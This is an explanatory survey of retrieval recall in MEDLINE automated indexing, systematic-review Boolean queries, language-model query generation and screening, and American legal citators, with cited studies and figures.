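| Who chose the headings | Records removed | Human studies among them | Clinical randomised trials among them |
|---|---|---|---|
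| Software alone | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.38%) |
| Software, then a human reviewer | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.23%) |
| People alone | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.20%) |

Among the removed records, the share that were human studies removed by mistake was nearly twice as high with software-only indexing as with human indexing. For clinical trials, the share was nearly seven times as high. These figures do not show what proportion of all human trials a reviewer would lose. The library was also moving journals to automation in stages, so the groups may differ in subject as well as in how their headings were assigned.

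The most common cause in every group was an article that described both animal and human research. Other causes mostly affected automated indexing. In 32 of the 205 cases, the abstract mentioned earlier animal work, but this was not a likely cause of any of the human indexers' errors. In another 39, the study involved an animal product such as meat or milk. Askin and colleagues advised particular caution with research on diet.

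### Apples that were not apples

To study false headings, Wilson collected all 1,705 records that software had placed under Malus, the genus of apple trees, by June 2024. Of these, 135 (7.9 percent) had nothing to do with the fruit or the tree, and another eight could not be checked.

Figures of speech such as "bad apples" caused 80 of the errors. Names and technical terms caused 50, including 23 references to the company Apple and two to apple snails. Acronyms caused four, and a mention of Isaac Newton caused one.

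Wilson started from records that already had the heading, so the study measures precision and cannot identify articles about apples that lacked it. "Apple" is also unusually common in idioms, so the error rate for most headings may well be lower. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly attributes the 135 errors to MTIX. Wilson found that MTIX had indexed 82 of the records, all correctly.

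### The library's case for MTIX

The library's strongest argument for automation is speed. Articles used to get their headings after one to three months, and now get them in about a day. A search by heading cannot find an article that has none, so faster indexing by itself raises recall for recent research.

The library also reports large gains in accuracy. It treats the headings chosen by human indexers as correct. Recall is the share of those headings that the software also assigned, and precision is the share of the software's headings that the indexers had also chosen. The National Library of Medicine (2024) compared both systems on about 32,000 articles. It also had indexers examine MTIX's apparent errors on 185 articles from a larger test set. The table also includes the library's earlier checks of MTIA.

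| Test | System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curators' review of about 20,000 records, 2022 | MTIA | 94% | 86% |
| Comparison with human indexing, about 500,000 records | MTIA | about 80% | 52–60% |
| Comparison with human indexing, about 32,000 records | MTIA | 74% | 49% |
| The same 32,000 records | MTIX | 76% | 72% |
| Comparison with human indexing, 185 articles | MTIX | 72% | 67% |
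| The same 185, counting equal or better choices as correct | MTIX | 88% | 69% |

MTIA looks far better in the curators' review than in the comparisons with human indexing. The curators started from the headings MTIA had already chosen and judged them against the title and abstract alone. The human indexers worked from the full article, which is closer to what a searcher wants the headings to describe.

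A query that requires two headings misses more articles than a query that requires one, as with the words joined by AND in the STAIRS test. If these averages applied to every heading and the omissions were independent, MTIA would have given both headings to 0.49 × 0.49, or 24 percent, of the articles to which indexers gave both. MTIX would have given both to 52 percent. Searchers who need high recall therefore also include ordinary words in their queries.

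The check of 185 articles supports the library's view that many of MTIX's apparent errors are reasonable choices. Indexers considered only 12 percent of its extra headings wrong. However, they judged that almost two thirds of the headings it omitted were for concepts it had missed altogether. Allowing for equivalent headings therefore raised precision by 16 points but recall by only two.

MTIX does best on organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy, and worse on psychology, sociology, policy and research methods. The library explains that human indexers labelled abstract subjects less consistently, so the system had less consistent examples to learn from. In the weaker areas, MTIX is more likely to omit a heading than to apply a wrong one.

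According to the National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024), people still review roughly a third of the articles, concentrating on genes, proteins and types of publication such as clinical trials. This review is less effective at adding missing headings than at removing false ones. *Still a filtering failure?* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2026) notes that curators generally do not add missing headings outside a narrow set.

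### Independent tests of MTIX

The same article repeats the test of the animal-study filter on records that MTIX indexed between May and December 2024. Of 2,285 records that the filter removed, 25 (1.1 percent) were human studies, compared with 4.2 percent for MTIA and 2.2 percent for human indexers in the earlier test. *Still a filtering failure?* (Ostapyk and Epp, 2025), an earlier poster on the results, reported that none of the 25 was in a clinical context.

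This is good evidence that MTIX has largely fixed the problem with the filter. It does not show that MTIX generally indexes better than people, because the human-indexed records came from earlier years and the filter depends on headings that MTIX handles unusually well. The library's own combined score for MTIX's precision and recall is 96 percent for Humans and 92 percent for Animals, compared with 74 percent for headings overall.

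Checking whether the headings miss key concepts, as Amar-Zifkin and colleagues did, is a harder test. In June 2026, Amar-Zifkin and Landry presented a plan to repeat that study on a large random sample of MTIX records (*Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*). This time, reviewers would agree on each article's key concepts before comparing them with its headings. They had no results yet, so the best available figure for MTIX's omissions is still the library's own.

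Better software does not automatically correct older records. Askin and colleagues found that some human studies mislabelled in the MTIA years still had the wrong headings years later. They also found that hundreds of reviews from that period had used the search strategy containing the filter. Nobody knows how many relevant studies those reviews missed, or whether including those studies would change any of the reviews' conclusions. The library has considered using MTIX to update old records, but only on a limited scale.

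*Characterizing curation* (2026) describes how corrections can change the headings on a record from one day to the next without notice to searchers. A reviewer who repeats an old query may therefore get different results even if nobody has published anything new.

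## Systematic reviews: designing a query that misses little

Medical reviewers search with long Boolean queries that combine MeSH headings with ordinary words. Information specialists (librarians trained in this kind of searching) can spend weeks writing these queries. The effort is worthwhile because a systematic review is an attempt to find every study on a narrow question. Reviewers judge each study against criteria set in advance and combine the results, often by averaging them in a meta-analysis.

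Missed studies can change a review's result. Suppose ten trials of equal size have tested a drug. Six found that it cut deaths by 30 percent and four found no effect, so the average reduction is 18 percent. If the four used an older name for the drug and the query omits it, the reviewers will report 30 percent. Misses unrelated to the results would only make the average less certain, but studies that use other words may come from another period, country or specialty, and their results may differ too. Lagisz and Nakagawa (2025) warn in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* that a search with low sensitivity, the reviewers' word for recall, can bias a review. They add that reviewers rarely check or report the sensitivity of their queries.

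A search with high recall usually has low precision. For *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026) screened 1,589 records from a Boolean search and kept 34, about 2 percent. Reviewers accept low precision because they can reject most records quickly. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes health care reviews and sets standards for them, estimates that one person can screen 60 to 120 abstracts an hour (quoted in the University of Newcastle's *Develop a search strategy*).

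### Building a query from blocks

Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022), a set of training slides, uses the example of whether helmets prevent head and facial injuries in cyclists. The specialist first splits the question into concepts. Many use the PICO scheme (population, intervention, comparison and outcome). Of these, the slides keep only the population (cyclists) and the intervention (helmets), and they add the study type (randomised trials).

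For each concept, the specialist lists every expression an author might have used, along with the matching subject headings. She joins the terms for one concept with OR to make a block, then joins the blocks with AND. In PubMed, a short version might look like this:

```
(bicycl*[tiab] OR cyclist*[tiab] OR cycling[tiab] OR bike*[tiab] OR Bicycling[mh])
AND
(helmet*[tiab] OR headgear[tiab] OR "head protection"[tiab] OR "Head Protective Devices"[mh])
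AND
(randomized[tiab] OR randomised[tiab] OR trial[tiab] OR "randomized controlled trial"[pt])
```

The tag [tiab] searches titles and abstracts, [mh] searches MeSH headings, and [pt] searches publication types. The asterisk stands for any ending, so "bicycl*" matches both "bicycle" and "bicyclist". A record has to match at least one term in every block. If the indexing software left out the heading for helmets, the word "helmet" in the abstract is enough to match that block. Ambiguous words do little harm inside a block. For example, "cycling" also matches papers on carbon cycling, but few of those mention helmets.

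The specialist then tests the query on seeds, studies she already knows are relevant. If the search misses a seed, she runs the blocks one at a time to see which one excludes it, and reads the record for terms she had not thought of. A seed called "Crash hats for young riders" might match neither of the first two blocks, so she could add "riders" to one and "crash hat" to the other. *Automatic Boolean query formulation for systematic review literature*, an early attempt to automate the job, describes specialists writing, testing and rewriting queries in this way, sometimes without deep knowledge of the review's topic.

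### When to drop a block

Joining blocks with AND lowers recall in the same way that joining words did in the STAIRS test. Suppose each of three blocks matches 90 percent of the relevant studies. If their misses are independent, the query finds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If all three blocks miss the same studies because their abstracts are uninformative, the query still finds 90 percent, and if each block misses different studies, it finds 70 percent. To reach 90 percent with independent misses, each block would need to match about 96.5 percent.

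Dropping the third block raises recall from 73 to 81 percent. Suppose there are 100 relevant studies and the shorter query returns 3,000 records instead of 1,000. The team finds about eight more studies by screening 2,000 more abstracts, which takes one person 17 to 33 hours at Cochrane's rate. Many teams would accept that extra work, but not if the shorter query returned 50,000 records.

The best blocks to drop are those for concepts that authors often leave out of their titles and abstracts. Outcomes are a common example, since a study may record facial injuries without mentioning them in its abstract. The block for randomised trials is also risky if the review accepts other study designs. Researchers can hardly assign people at random to ride without a helmet, so much of the evidence comes from comparing injured cyclists who wore one with those who did not, and the block will exclude many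 of these studies.

Cochrane's standards require reviewers to build the search around the main concepts and to "maximize sensitivity whilst striving for reasonable precision". An older edition of its handbook advised using few concepts but many terms for each. Screening software makes it easier to handle the extra results from such a broad search. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a system for automating reviews, reports that in a 2025 test on three reviews, 18 language models cut one reviewer's screening work by 33 to 93 percent. The reduction depended strongly on how the researchers worded the criteria.

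### Where the terms come from

In the conceptual method, the specialist thinks of terms for the concepts, with help from pilot searches, thesauruses and the review team. In the objective method, a program counts how often each word occurs in the seeds and in the whole database. A word that appears in half the seeds but only 1 percent of other records is a promising search term. The specialist builds the query from such words and tests it, preferably on seeds she did not use to choose the words.

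The objective method can find words the specialist would never have thought of, such as "crash hat", while the conceptual method can supply words that appear in none of the seeds. Specialists can combine the two by adding the program's suggestions to their own lists.

Another specialist can then check the query, usually with the PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies) guideline. She checks whether the concepts fit the question, whether AND and OR are used correctly, and whether headings or text words are missing. She also looks for spelling and syntax errors and for limits that exclude too much. Since two people seldom choose the same words for the same thing, a second specialist may well think of terms the first left out.

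### How seeds can hide missing words

Relative recall, which measures the result of the seed test, is the share of known relevant studies that the query retrieves. A query that finds 18 of 20 has a relative recall of 90 percent. With only 20 studies, that figure is imprecise: even if they were a random sample of all the relevant studies, the query's true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 70 and 97 percent.

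However, the seeds are seldom a random sample. Suppose that 80 of 100 relevant studies use the word "helmet" and the other 20 use only "headgear" or "crash hat". A specialist searches for "bicycle helmet", picks ten seeds from the results, and writes a query without the other two terms. The query retrieves all ten seeds, so its relative recall is 100 percent, but its true recall is at most 80 percent. Collecting more seeds with the same search would not reveal the problem. Ten seeds drawn at random from all 100 studies would include at least one of the missing 20 about nine times in ten.

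The objective method has the same weakness, because it cannot suggest a word that none of the seeds contains. It therefore helps to collect seeds in ways that don't depend on the query's words, such as asking experts or following citations. Earlier reviews are useful too, but any based on similar search words will have the same gaps.

### What citation searching adds

In 2005, Greenhalgh and Peacock examined how they had found the sources for a large review of the spread of innovations in health services. Following references and citations had produced more of the sources than the database searches they had planned at the start.

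*Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice* relied on forward citation searching to find projects that had used a particular framework for putting research into practice. A trial search of two databases had found few abstracts that mentioned using the framework, so the researchers instead used three citation databases to collect papers that cited its original article between 2006 and July 2013. This avoided the problem of varying terminology, but it also brought in papers that cited the framework only in passing.

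Citation searching usually starts from studies the query has found, so it can still miss the "crash hat" studies if no citations link them to the rest, as with Swanson's papers on fish oil.

Current guidance treats citation searching as an addition to the query. Cochrane's standards require backward searching, through reference lists, according to *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews*. *Using citation tracking for systematic literature searching* sets out a plan to develop more detailed advice through a review of the evidence and a Delphi study, in which experts work towards agreement over several rounds of questions. The resulting TARCiS statement, published in 2024, recommends that reviewers seriously consider searching both backward and forward when a topic is hard to capture in words, but does not specifically recommend this for topics that are easy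 to search.

### Can a language model write the query?

Language models are trained on so much medical text that they should be able to supply many of the synonyms a specialist has to look for. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, tested this on two collections of published reviews. CLEF TAR has 72 reviews of diagnostic test accuracy, and the Seed Collection has 40 review topics with the seed studies the reviewers had used. The researchers gave ChatGPT each review's title, ran the query it wrote in PubMed, and compared the results with the studies the reviewers had judged relevant.

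A plain request to ChatGPT produced queries that found 13 percent of the relevant studies in CLEF TAR. Adding an example of a good query raised this to 50 percent, far below the 83 percent for the experts' original queries. ChatGPT's queries were more precise than the experts', so they might suit a quick review but not one that aims to find everything.

The researchers also tried a guided prompt based on the objective method. ChatGPT extracted terms from a seed, sorted them into health conditions, treatments and study designs, joined them into blocks, and added headings. With a well-chosen seed, the resulting queries found 52 percent of the relevant studies in the Seed Collection, compared with 13 percent for the prompt with an example. But when the researchers repeated the guided prompt with the same seed, recall on some topics ranged from zero to 100 percent. Even with the best single prompt,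 55 percent of the MeSH terms ChatGPT wrote did not exist.

In *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with several models, running each prompt five or ten times. Their best recall on CLEF TAR was 15 percent. With the guided prompt, none of the models came near the original results, and one failed to produce a query in 45 percent of its attempts. The researchers also found 1,771 queries with misplaced parentheses.

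Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, traced most of the disagreement to two differences in method. In 2023 they had discarded malformed queries and asked ChatGPT to try again, but the 2024 team ran queries without checking them, and many returned nothing. The 2024 team also picked seeds for the guided prompt at random, whereas the original result came from the best seed for each topic. When Wang and colleagues let each model try up to 20 times to produce a valid query, recall rose.

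| Who wrote the query | Recall, CLEF TAR | Precision, CLEF TAR | Recall, Seed Collection | Precision, Seed Collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 84% | 2.1% | 72% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT, 2023 study | 50% | 7.5% | 13% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5, 2024 study | 14% | 28.4% | 21% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5, 2025 study | 51% | 10.6% | 29% | 7.7% |
| o1, 2025 study | 65% | 10.8% | 58% | 5.2% |

The rows for ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 show the prompt with an example query. The row for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, shows the prompt that gave its highest recall.

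The reassessment explains why the two earlier studies disagreed, but its support for the guided prompt is weaker than it may seem. Wang and colleagues could identify the best seed only by checking each query against the known answers, which a reviewer with a new question can't do. They therefore also joined the queries from all the seeds with OR. With GPT-3.5, the combined queries found 74 percent of the relevant studies, slightly more than the experts' queries, but only about one result in 5,000 was relevant.

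One of the Seed topics, a review of immune responses to rabies vaccination, shows how a single block can ruin a query. The expert query found 95 percent of the relevant studies and o1's found 82 percent. The queries by GPT-4 and two other models found none, because each included a block requiring words such as "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". The models had apparently taken these words from the review's title, but the reviewers needed original research.

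The reviews in these tests are public, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would inflate recall. The tests can also underrate a model. The 2023 study notes that the relevance labels come from records found by the original queries, so if a model's query finds a relevant study that uses different words, that study may have no label and count as a mistake. The tests can therefore show how well a model reproduces an expert's search, but not whether it would have found studies the expert missed.

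JBI, which publishes guidance for reviewers, suggests using chatbots to propose synonyms and find seed studies, but warns that ChatGPT's queries may miss studies. This advice is sensible because a specialist can easily check suggested synonyms but cannot tell from a finished query which studies it has missed.

### Training a model on search results

In *AutoBool*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026) trained models to write queries by rewarding them for what the queries found. They collected 65,588 published reviews, treated the papers cited in each review's results section as relevant, and used the older half of the reviews for training. For each review, the model wrote four queries, a program ran them in PubMed and scored the results, and training made the model more likely to write queries like the higher-scoring ones. The method needs no example queries to learn from, which matters because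 even experts' queries are often far from ideal.

The score for a query that finds at least one relevant paper is

score = 10 × r + 10 × r^α × log₁₀₁(1 + 100 × p)

where r is recall, p is precision, and α controls how much precision counts when recall is low. With α = 1, a query with 70 percent recall and 3 percent precision scores 7 + 2.1, or 9.1. Doubling its precision to 6 percent adds only about 0.8. A query with 6 percent precision but 20 percent recall scores just 2.8, so the model cannot do well by returning a few safe results. The researchers also gave points for correct format and syntax and took points away for empty results.

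They tested the models on 1,000 reviews published after 1 November 2024. The best version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, reached 70 percent recall and 3 percent precision. Before training, it reached at most 35 percent recall. OpenAI's much larger o3, without special training for the task, reached 69 percent recall and 6 percent precision. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

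On CLEF TAR, the trained model's recall was 84 percent, against 85 percent for the experts, and it returned an average of 818 records instead of their 14,327. On the Seed Collection, its recall was 68 percent against their 72 percent. These averages hide how often individual queries failed. On the 1,000 newer reviews, only 32 percent of the model's queries found more than 90 percent of the relevant papers.

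Recall fell from 70 to 64 percent when the researchers rewarded the model for recall alone, and to 37 percent when they rewarded it for F3, a standard measure that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. A measure that seems suitable for judging queries may therefore be a poor reward for training a model to write them.

Recall was highest for topics with a settled name, such as the eye disease keratoconus. It was low for broad terms such as "validation" and "algorithm", and for concepts with many variants. Authors are likely to word these topics differently, so recall is low where help with vocabulary would be most useful. The training labels may make this worse. A review can cite only the papers its authors found, so the model gets no reward for finding a paper they missed because of its wording.

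Most of this evidence comes from medicine, which has the MeSH indexing vocabulary and a long tradition of careful searching. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) provides 1,212 reviews with their original Boolean queries, so researchers can now run similar tests in a field without such a vocabulary.

### From the search results to the final list

Some newer systems automate the work that follows the search. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that screens papers, extracts data from them and records a reason for each decision. Reviewers can then check the rejected papers for mistakes, but this won't reveal papers that the query missed.

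*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested searching and selection together on 86 published meta-analyses. The systems searched a collection of 140,585 PubMed records for the articles the original reviewers had included. The best retriever, a dense model trained for this task, placed an average of 92 percent of them in its first 200 results. It did worst on two questions whose main concepts seldom appear in titles or abstracts, one of which was about how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes.

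Much larger losses came afterward, when three language models read the titles and abstracts of the 200 results and wrote a report naming the studies to include. Their lists contained only 48 to 51 percent of the correct articles. One of the models, GPT-5.4, still listed only 48 percent when the researchers gave it nothing but the correct articles.

The models may have named only some of the studies they considered eligible, as people do when summarizing. But this cannot fully explain the losses, because another system judged each article separately before writing and still accepted only 49 percent of the correct articles it had retrieved. The losses might be smaller with the full texts, since some criteria are hard to judge from an abstract.

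Better searching did help GPT-Researcher, an agent that runs several searches. When the researchers moved the correct articles to the top of its search results, the share of them it retrieved rose from 72 to 94 percent, and the share in its final list rose from 30 to 49 percent. Searching would probably be harder in a real review than in this test, because Xie and colleagues built the collection partly by looking up the titles of included studies, so it contained every correct article.

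Systems that search the open web can also miss papers they cannot access. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compares AI tools with a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. It recommends searching with subscription access, noting where publishers block the tool, and checking whether older articles or particular publishers' journals are missing from the results.

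## Legal citators: following citations instead of words

Medical reviewers use citation searching to supplement a query, but American lawyers have depended on it since the nineteenth century because of precedent. A court normally has to follow its own earlier decisions and those of the courts above it, so lawyers build their arguments on past decisions about similar points of law. But a later court can overrule a decision, declaring that courts should no longer follow it, so lawyers have to check how later courts treated a case before they rely on it.

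Lawyers use a citator to find the later decisions that cite a case, whatever words those decisions use. The citator labels how each later court treated the case. The most serious label is "overruled". "Criticised" means that the later court found fault with the reasoning, and "distinguished" means that it considered the facts too different for the case to apply. The two leading American citators are Shepard's, owned by LexisNexis, and KeyCite, part of Westlaw.

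### From Shepard's to the Science Citation Index

Shepard's, a legal citator that has existed since 1873, lists the later decisions that cite a case. *Citation Indexes* (Weinstock, 1971) explains a printed entry with an invented case, 101 Mass. 210, which would begin on page 210 of volume 101 of the Massachusetts reports. Below it is a column of later decisions written in the same format. An "a" beside 130 Mass. 89 means that this decision affirmed the case, a "q" beside 192 Mass. 69 means that it was questioned there, and an "o" beside 221 Mass. 310 means that it was overruled. A lawyer who reads down the column learns that she can't use 101 Mass. 210 as a precedent, without having to guess how any of the judges described the subject.

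In 1953 William Adair, a former vice president of the Shepard's company, read a newspaper report about a symposium on indexing medical literature and wrote to the organisers to suggest using the legal method. Eugene Garfield, who worked on the organisers' indexing project, saw that it could apply to scientific papers in general.

Garfield's main argument in *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955) is that no indexer can foresee every use of a paper. An author who cites a paper has found a use for it, and in effect indexes it from a new point of view. Garfield compared citing authors to "an army of indexers", and they do this work without being hired for it. They also help when vocabulary changes, because an author who cites a 40-year-old paper has already worked out what its old terms mean.

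Garfield tried the idea on a 1946 paper by Hans Selye about the "general adaptation syndrome", the body's response to prolonged stress. He checked the reference lists of more than 500 later articles in one journal and found 23 that cited Selye. Their subjects included gout, the salt content of sweat, and fertility in paraplegic men. A leading medical index of the time covered all 23 articles but listed none of them under "Adaptation". Many of the citations were only passing mentions, so a reader following them would also have found a lot of material that wasn't useful.

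The first *Science Citation Index* came out in 1963 with 1.4 million citations from 613 journals. Weinstock illustrates what it could add with a 1963 paper on seasonal variation in births, which the main medical index had filed under "Periodicity".

### Subject digests and full-text searches

Lawyers can also search by subject. Editors at West, which publishes Westlaw, summarise each point of law in a decision in a short headnote and file it under a topic and a "Key Number". *Westlaw Digest System and Lexis Headnote System* (Sasala, 2011) likens this system to a huge outline of American law. Key Numbers work much like MeSH headings, so a lawyer who looks under one number will miss a decision that an editor filed under another.

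Searching the full text doesn't depend on the editors, but the results vary greatly between services. For *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian at the University of Colorado, ran the same searches in six legal databases, limiting them by jurisdiction so that each service searched much the same decisions. On average, 40 percent of the cases in the top ten results appeared in only one database, and about 7 percent appeared in all six. In Westlaw, 67 percent of the results were relevant, compared with 57 percent in Lexis and about 40 percent in each of the other four. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) looked at her figures for Lexis and Westlaw alone and found that 72 percent of the cases appeared in only one of the two. Mart collected the data in 2015, and the ABA Journal's *Results May Vary* warns that the services have changed their algorithms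 since then.

Citators should agree more, because whether one decision cites another is a matter of record. Mart tested this with pairs of matching headnotes from Lexis and Westlaw. For example, headnote 7 of *Brown v. Board of Education* on Lexis covers the same point as headnote 8 on Westlaw (Gallagher Law Library, 2010). *The Relevance of Results Generated by Human Indexing and Computer Algorithms* (Mart, 2010) covered ten pairs, and *The Case for Curation* (Mart, 2013) extended the work to 90 cases. For each pair, Mart looked up the headnote in each service's digest and citator and judged whether the results were relevant.

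The digest compiled by people did better than the one on Lexis, which relied mainly on software. The citators overlapped by only about a third. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) reports that in the 2013 study, 42 percent of Shepard's results were relevant and absent from KeyCite's, and 31 percent of KeyCite's results were relevant and absent from Shepard's.

Mart asked for later decisions on one point of law, so each service had to match citing decisions to a headnote as well as record the citations. That matching is a judgement about subject matter and can be wrong, as any subject label can. The results therefore do not show that each citator had overlooked most of the citations. A lawyer who wants high recall should start from the full list of citing decisions, even though it takes longer to read.

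### How a citation crosses between areas of law

Suppose a lawyer represents a company whose records vanished from a cloud provider's servers. Nobody knows why, and she wants to argue that the provider has to explain the loss. Searches for "cloud storage" and "data loss" return decisions about the small print in software contracts. Then a colleague remembers a 1931 case in which a warehouse lost a farmer's grain. The court decided that the warehouse had to show what had happened, because the farmer had no way to find out.

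The citator lists 60 later decisions that cite the grain case. Most are about crops, furs and parked cars, but one from 2009 is about a laboratory that lost a photographer's digital files. The judge cited the grain case for its rule about who must explain a loss, and never used the words "warehouse" or "cloud". A digest might file the grain case under warehouses and the photography case under contracts, but the citator connects them in one step. The lawyer can then look up the 2009 decision in the citator to see whether anyone has applied it to cloud storage.

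As in any citation search, she needed a starting document, which her colleague supplied, and a judge who had already connected grain with digital files.

### Changes in the law that leave no citation

A missing citation is more dangerous when the later decision contradicts the earlier one. A court overrules a case *sub silentio* (silently) when it adopts an incompatible rule without mentioning the case. A citator then shows no sign of the conflict, at least until a later court cites the old case and points it out.

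TechBuzz (2026) gives a possible example from Utah. A new citator from Filevine, a legal software company, flagged *Cox v. Utah Mortgage and Loan Corp.* as working against the approach in *Brinkerhoff v. Salt Lake City*, a 1962 decision, even though *Cox* does not cite *Brinkerhoff*. The tool follows citations, but it also searches for later opinions close in meaning to a passage the lawyer highlights. A language model then analyses both sets of results. A single analysis can take tens of thousands of model calls.

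Filevine tested the tool on cases where a later court had said that one opinion overruled another. Filevine says that when the overruling opinion never mentioned the earlier case, its tool found the connection almost every time and the established citators almost never did. These were small internal tests by the seller. They also included only conflicts that a judge had later described, and a tool that can read the judge's description has an easier task than one looking for a conflict nobody has noticed.

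Legislatures can undermine a decision in the same way, by changing the statute that the court applied. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions from Thai courts and found that 50.7 percent cited law that the legislature had since amended or repealed. In a 2014 case, the Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to a payment from her dead sister's social security fund because the version of the law that applied did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 version does, so someone who reads only the decision would get the wrong answer for a similar claim today.

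Not every amendment changes the outcome. When the researchers gave language models the current text instead of the text in force at the time, scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 on questions where the rule had changed, but not on questions where only the wording had changed. The 50.7 percent is therefore the share of decisions that need checking, and many of them would still be sound.

Courts also apply statutes without naming them, which hides those decisions from anyone following citations. Under article 2274 of the French Civil Code, for example, courts should presume good faith. A judge may apply this by writing only that growing rent arrears do not prove bad faith. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,015 pairs, each consisting of a court passage and an article it might be applying. To find the pairs, they trained a dense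 retriever on passages with explicit citations, hiding the article numbers so that it had to learn from the reasoning. They then used it to find likely articles for passages without citations, and kept the pairs that OpenAI's o3 accepted as matches.

Two legal experts disagreed on a third of the pairs, and another expert decided those. The experts accepted 450 pairs and rejected 565. The best combination of models reached an F1 score of 0.70 (F1 weights precision and recall equally). About two thirds of its false alarms were on pairs the experts had disagreed about. Ranking the pairs by how many models accepted them gave more useful results. Of the top 200, 76 percent were correct, compared with 44 percent of all the pairs. A lawyer could use such a list to supplement a citator, but because experts disagree, even a perfect system could not settle every case.

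### Hellyer's test of three citators

A citator may list a citation but label it wrongly. Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the best-known test of this in 2018. He took 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had published in January 1984 and looked them up in Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg's BCite. He collected 357 pairs, each a case and a later decision citing it, that at least one of the three citators had labelled negative. He then read the later decisions and judged for himself how they treated the earlier cases.

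All three citators labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15 percent. They labeled it as the same kind of negative treatment in 40. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports Hellyer's overall failure rates as 33 percent for Shepard's, 38 percent for KeyCite and 72 percent for BCite. These rates count negative treatment that a citator either missed or described wrongly.

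These figures leave out any negative treatment that all three citators missed. They also depend on Hellyer's reading of the opinions, and all the cited cases come from one court in one month. However, the citators' results conflicted so often that at least one citator must have been wrong in many of the relationships, no matter who read the opinions.

Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, notes that the citators had more trouble interpreting decisions than finding them. They left out only unpublished decisions, which usually matter less as precedents. Some of the labelling errors were serious. The sample contained four cases that the US Supreme Court had later overruled. Each citator gave at least one of these a milder label, and one did so for three. A lawyer would still find the Supreme Court's decision in the list, but may never open it if it is labelled "distinguished".

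Hellyer also found that one wrong label can lead to others. Suppose the Supreme Court overrules a case, but an editor labels the treatment "distinguished". A lower court later remarks that the case is no longer good law. The correct label for that remark is "overruling recognised", but an editor who checks the existing record will see no overruling and may choose a milder label, which then seems to confirm the first one.

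A record can mislead language models in much the same way. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), researchers asked models whether a cited document was still in force and gave them a record of which documents had replaced which. With a correct record, the models did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the models caught markedly fewer of those outdated documents than they had from the texts alone. Describing the record as unverified or incomplete largely corrected this for three of the four models, but they also went back to raising the false alarms they had raised without a record.

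### Newer comparisons by companies that sell citators

Hellyer's figures describe the citators as they were in 2018, and their owners may have improved them since. Newer comparisons come mostly from vendors. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard’s Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* (2025) compared the two services on 1,000 insurance and construction cases. Shepard's gave some kind of analysis for 96.2 percent of them and KeyCite for 17.9 percent. This comparison counts labels without checking whether they are correct, and Shepard's labels many cases that no court has criticised. KeyCite marked 3.5 percent of the cases as no longer good law, the most serious label, and Shepard's marked 3.2 percent, but they did not necessarily mark the same cases.

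John Rizner, who led the development of Filevine's citator, looked up one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, in Westlaw and Lexis. Westlaw listed 28 published decisions that treated it negatively, and Lexis listed 13. He put the overlap at about 41 percent, which would fit 12 shared decisions out of 29 in total. If so, Westlaw had 16 decisions that Lexis lacked, and Lexis had one that Westlaw lacked. One case chosen by a competitor is weak evidence about either service in general, and a longer list may also include more decisions wrongly marked as negative.

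### Can language models label the treatment?

Labelling takes a great deal of reading, so language models are an obvious tool for it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested them on 236 Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled earlier ones. They gave each model the full text of a decision, typically around 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73 percent correctly and GPT-5 71 percent. Some wrong answers named only one of several overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion merely mentioned.

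The models did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 was right on 82 percent of decisions since 1954 but only 35 percent of those from 1810 to 1881, although the older group had just 17 decisions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to archaic legal language and older citation styles. Unfamiliar wording may therefore make a relevant passage harder to find even within a single document.

*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests whether models can label the relationship between two cases, not whether they can find the relevant passage. Demir and Canbaz used the 239 of Hellyer's relationships that he had not marked as ambiguous and for which they could get the full text of the later decision. They gave each model only the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label that Hellyer considered acceptable.

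Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad labels, at 79.1 percent, and GPT-5-mini scored highest with the detailed labels that citators use, at 67.7 percent. These scores are less impressive than they look because most of the relationships were of the same kind. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65 percent on the broad labels, and always answering "distinguished" would have scored 55 percent on the detailed ones.

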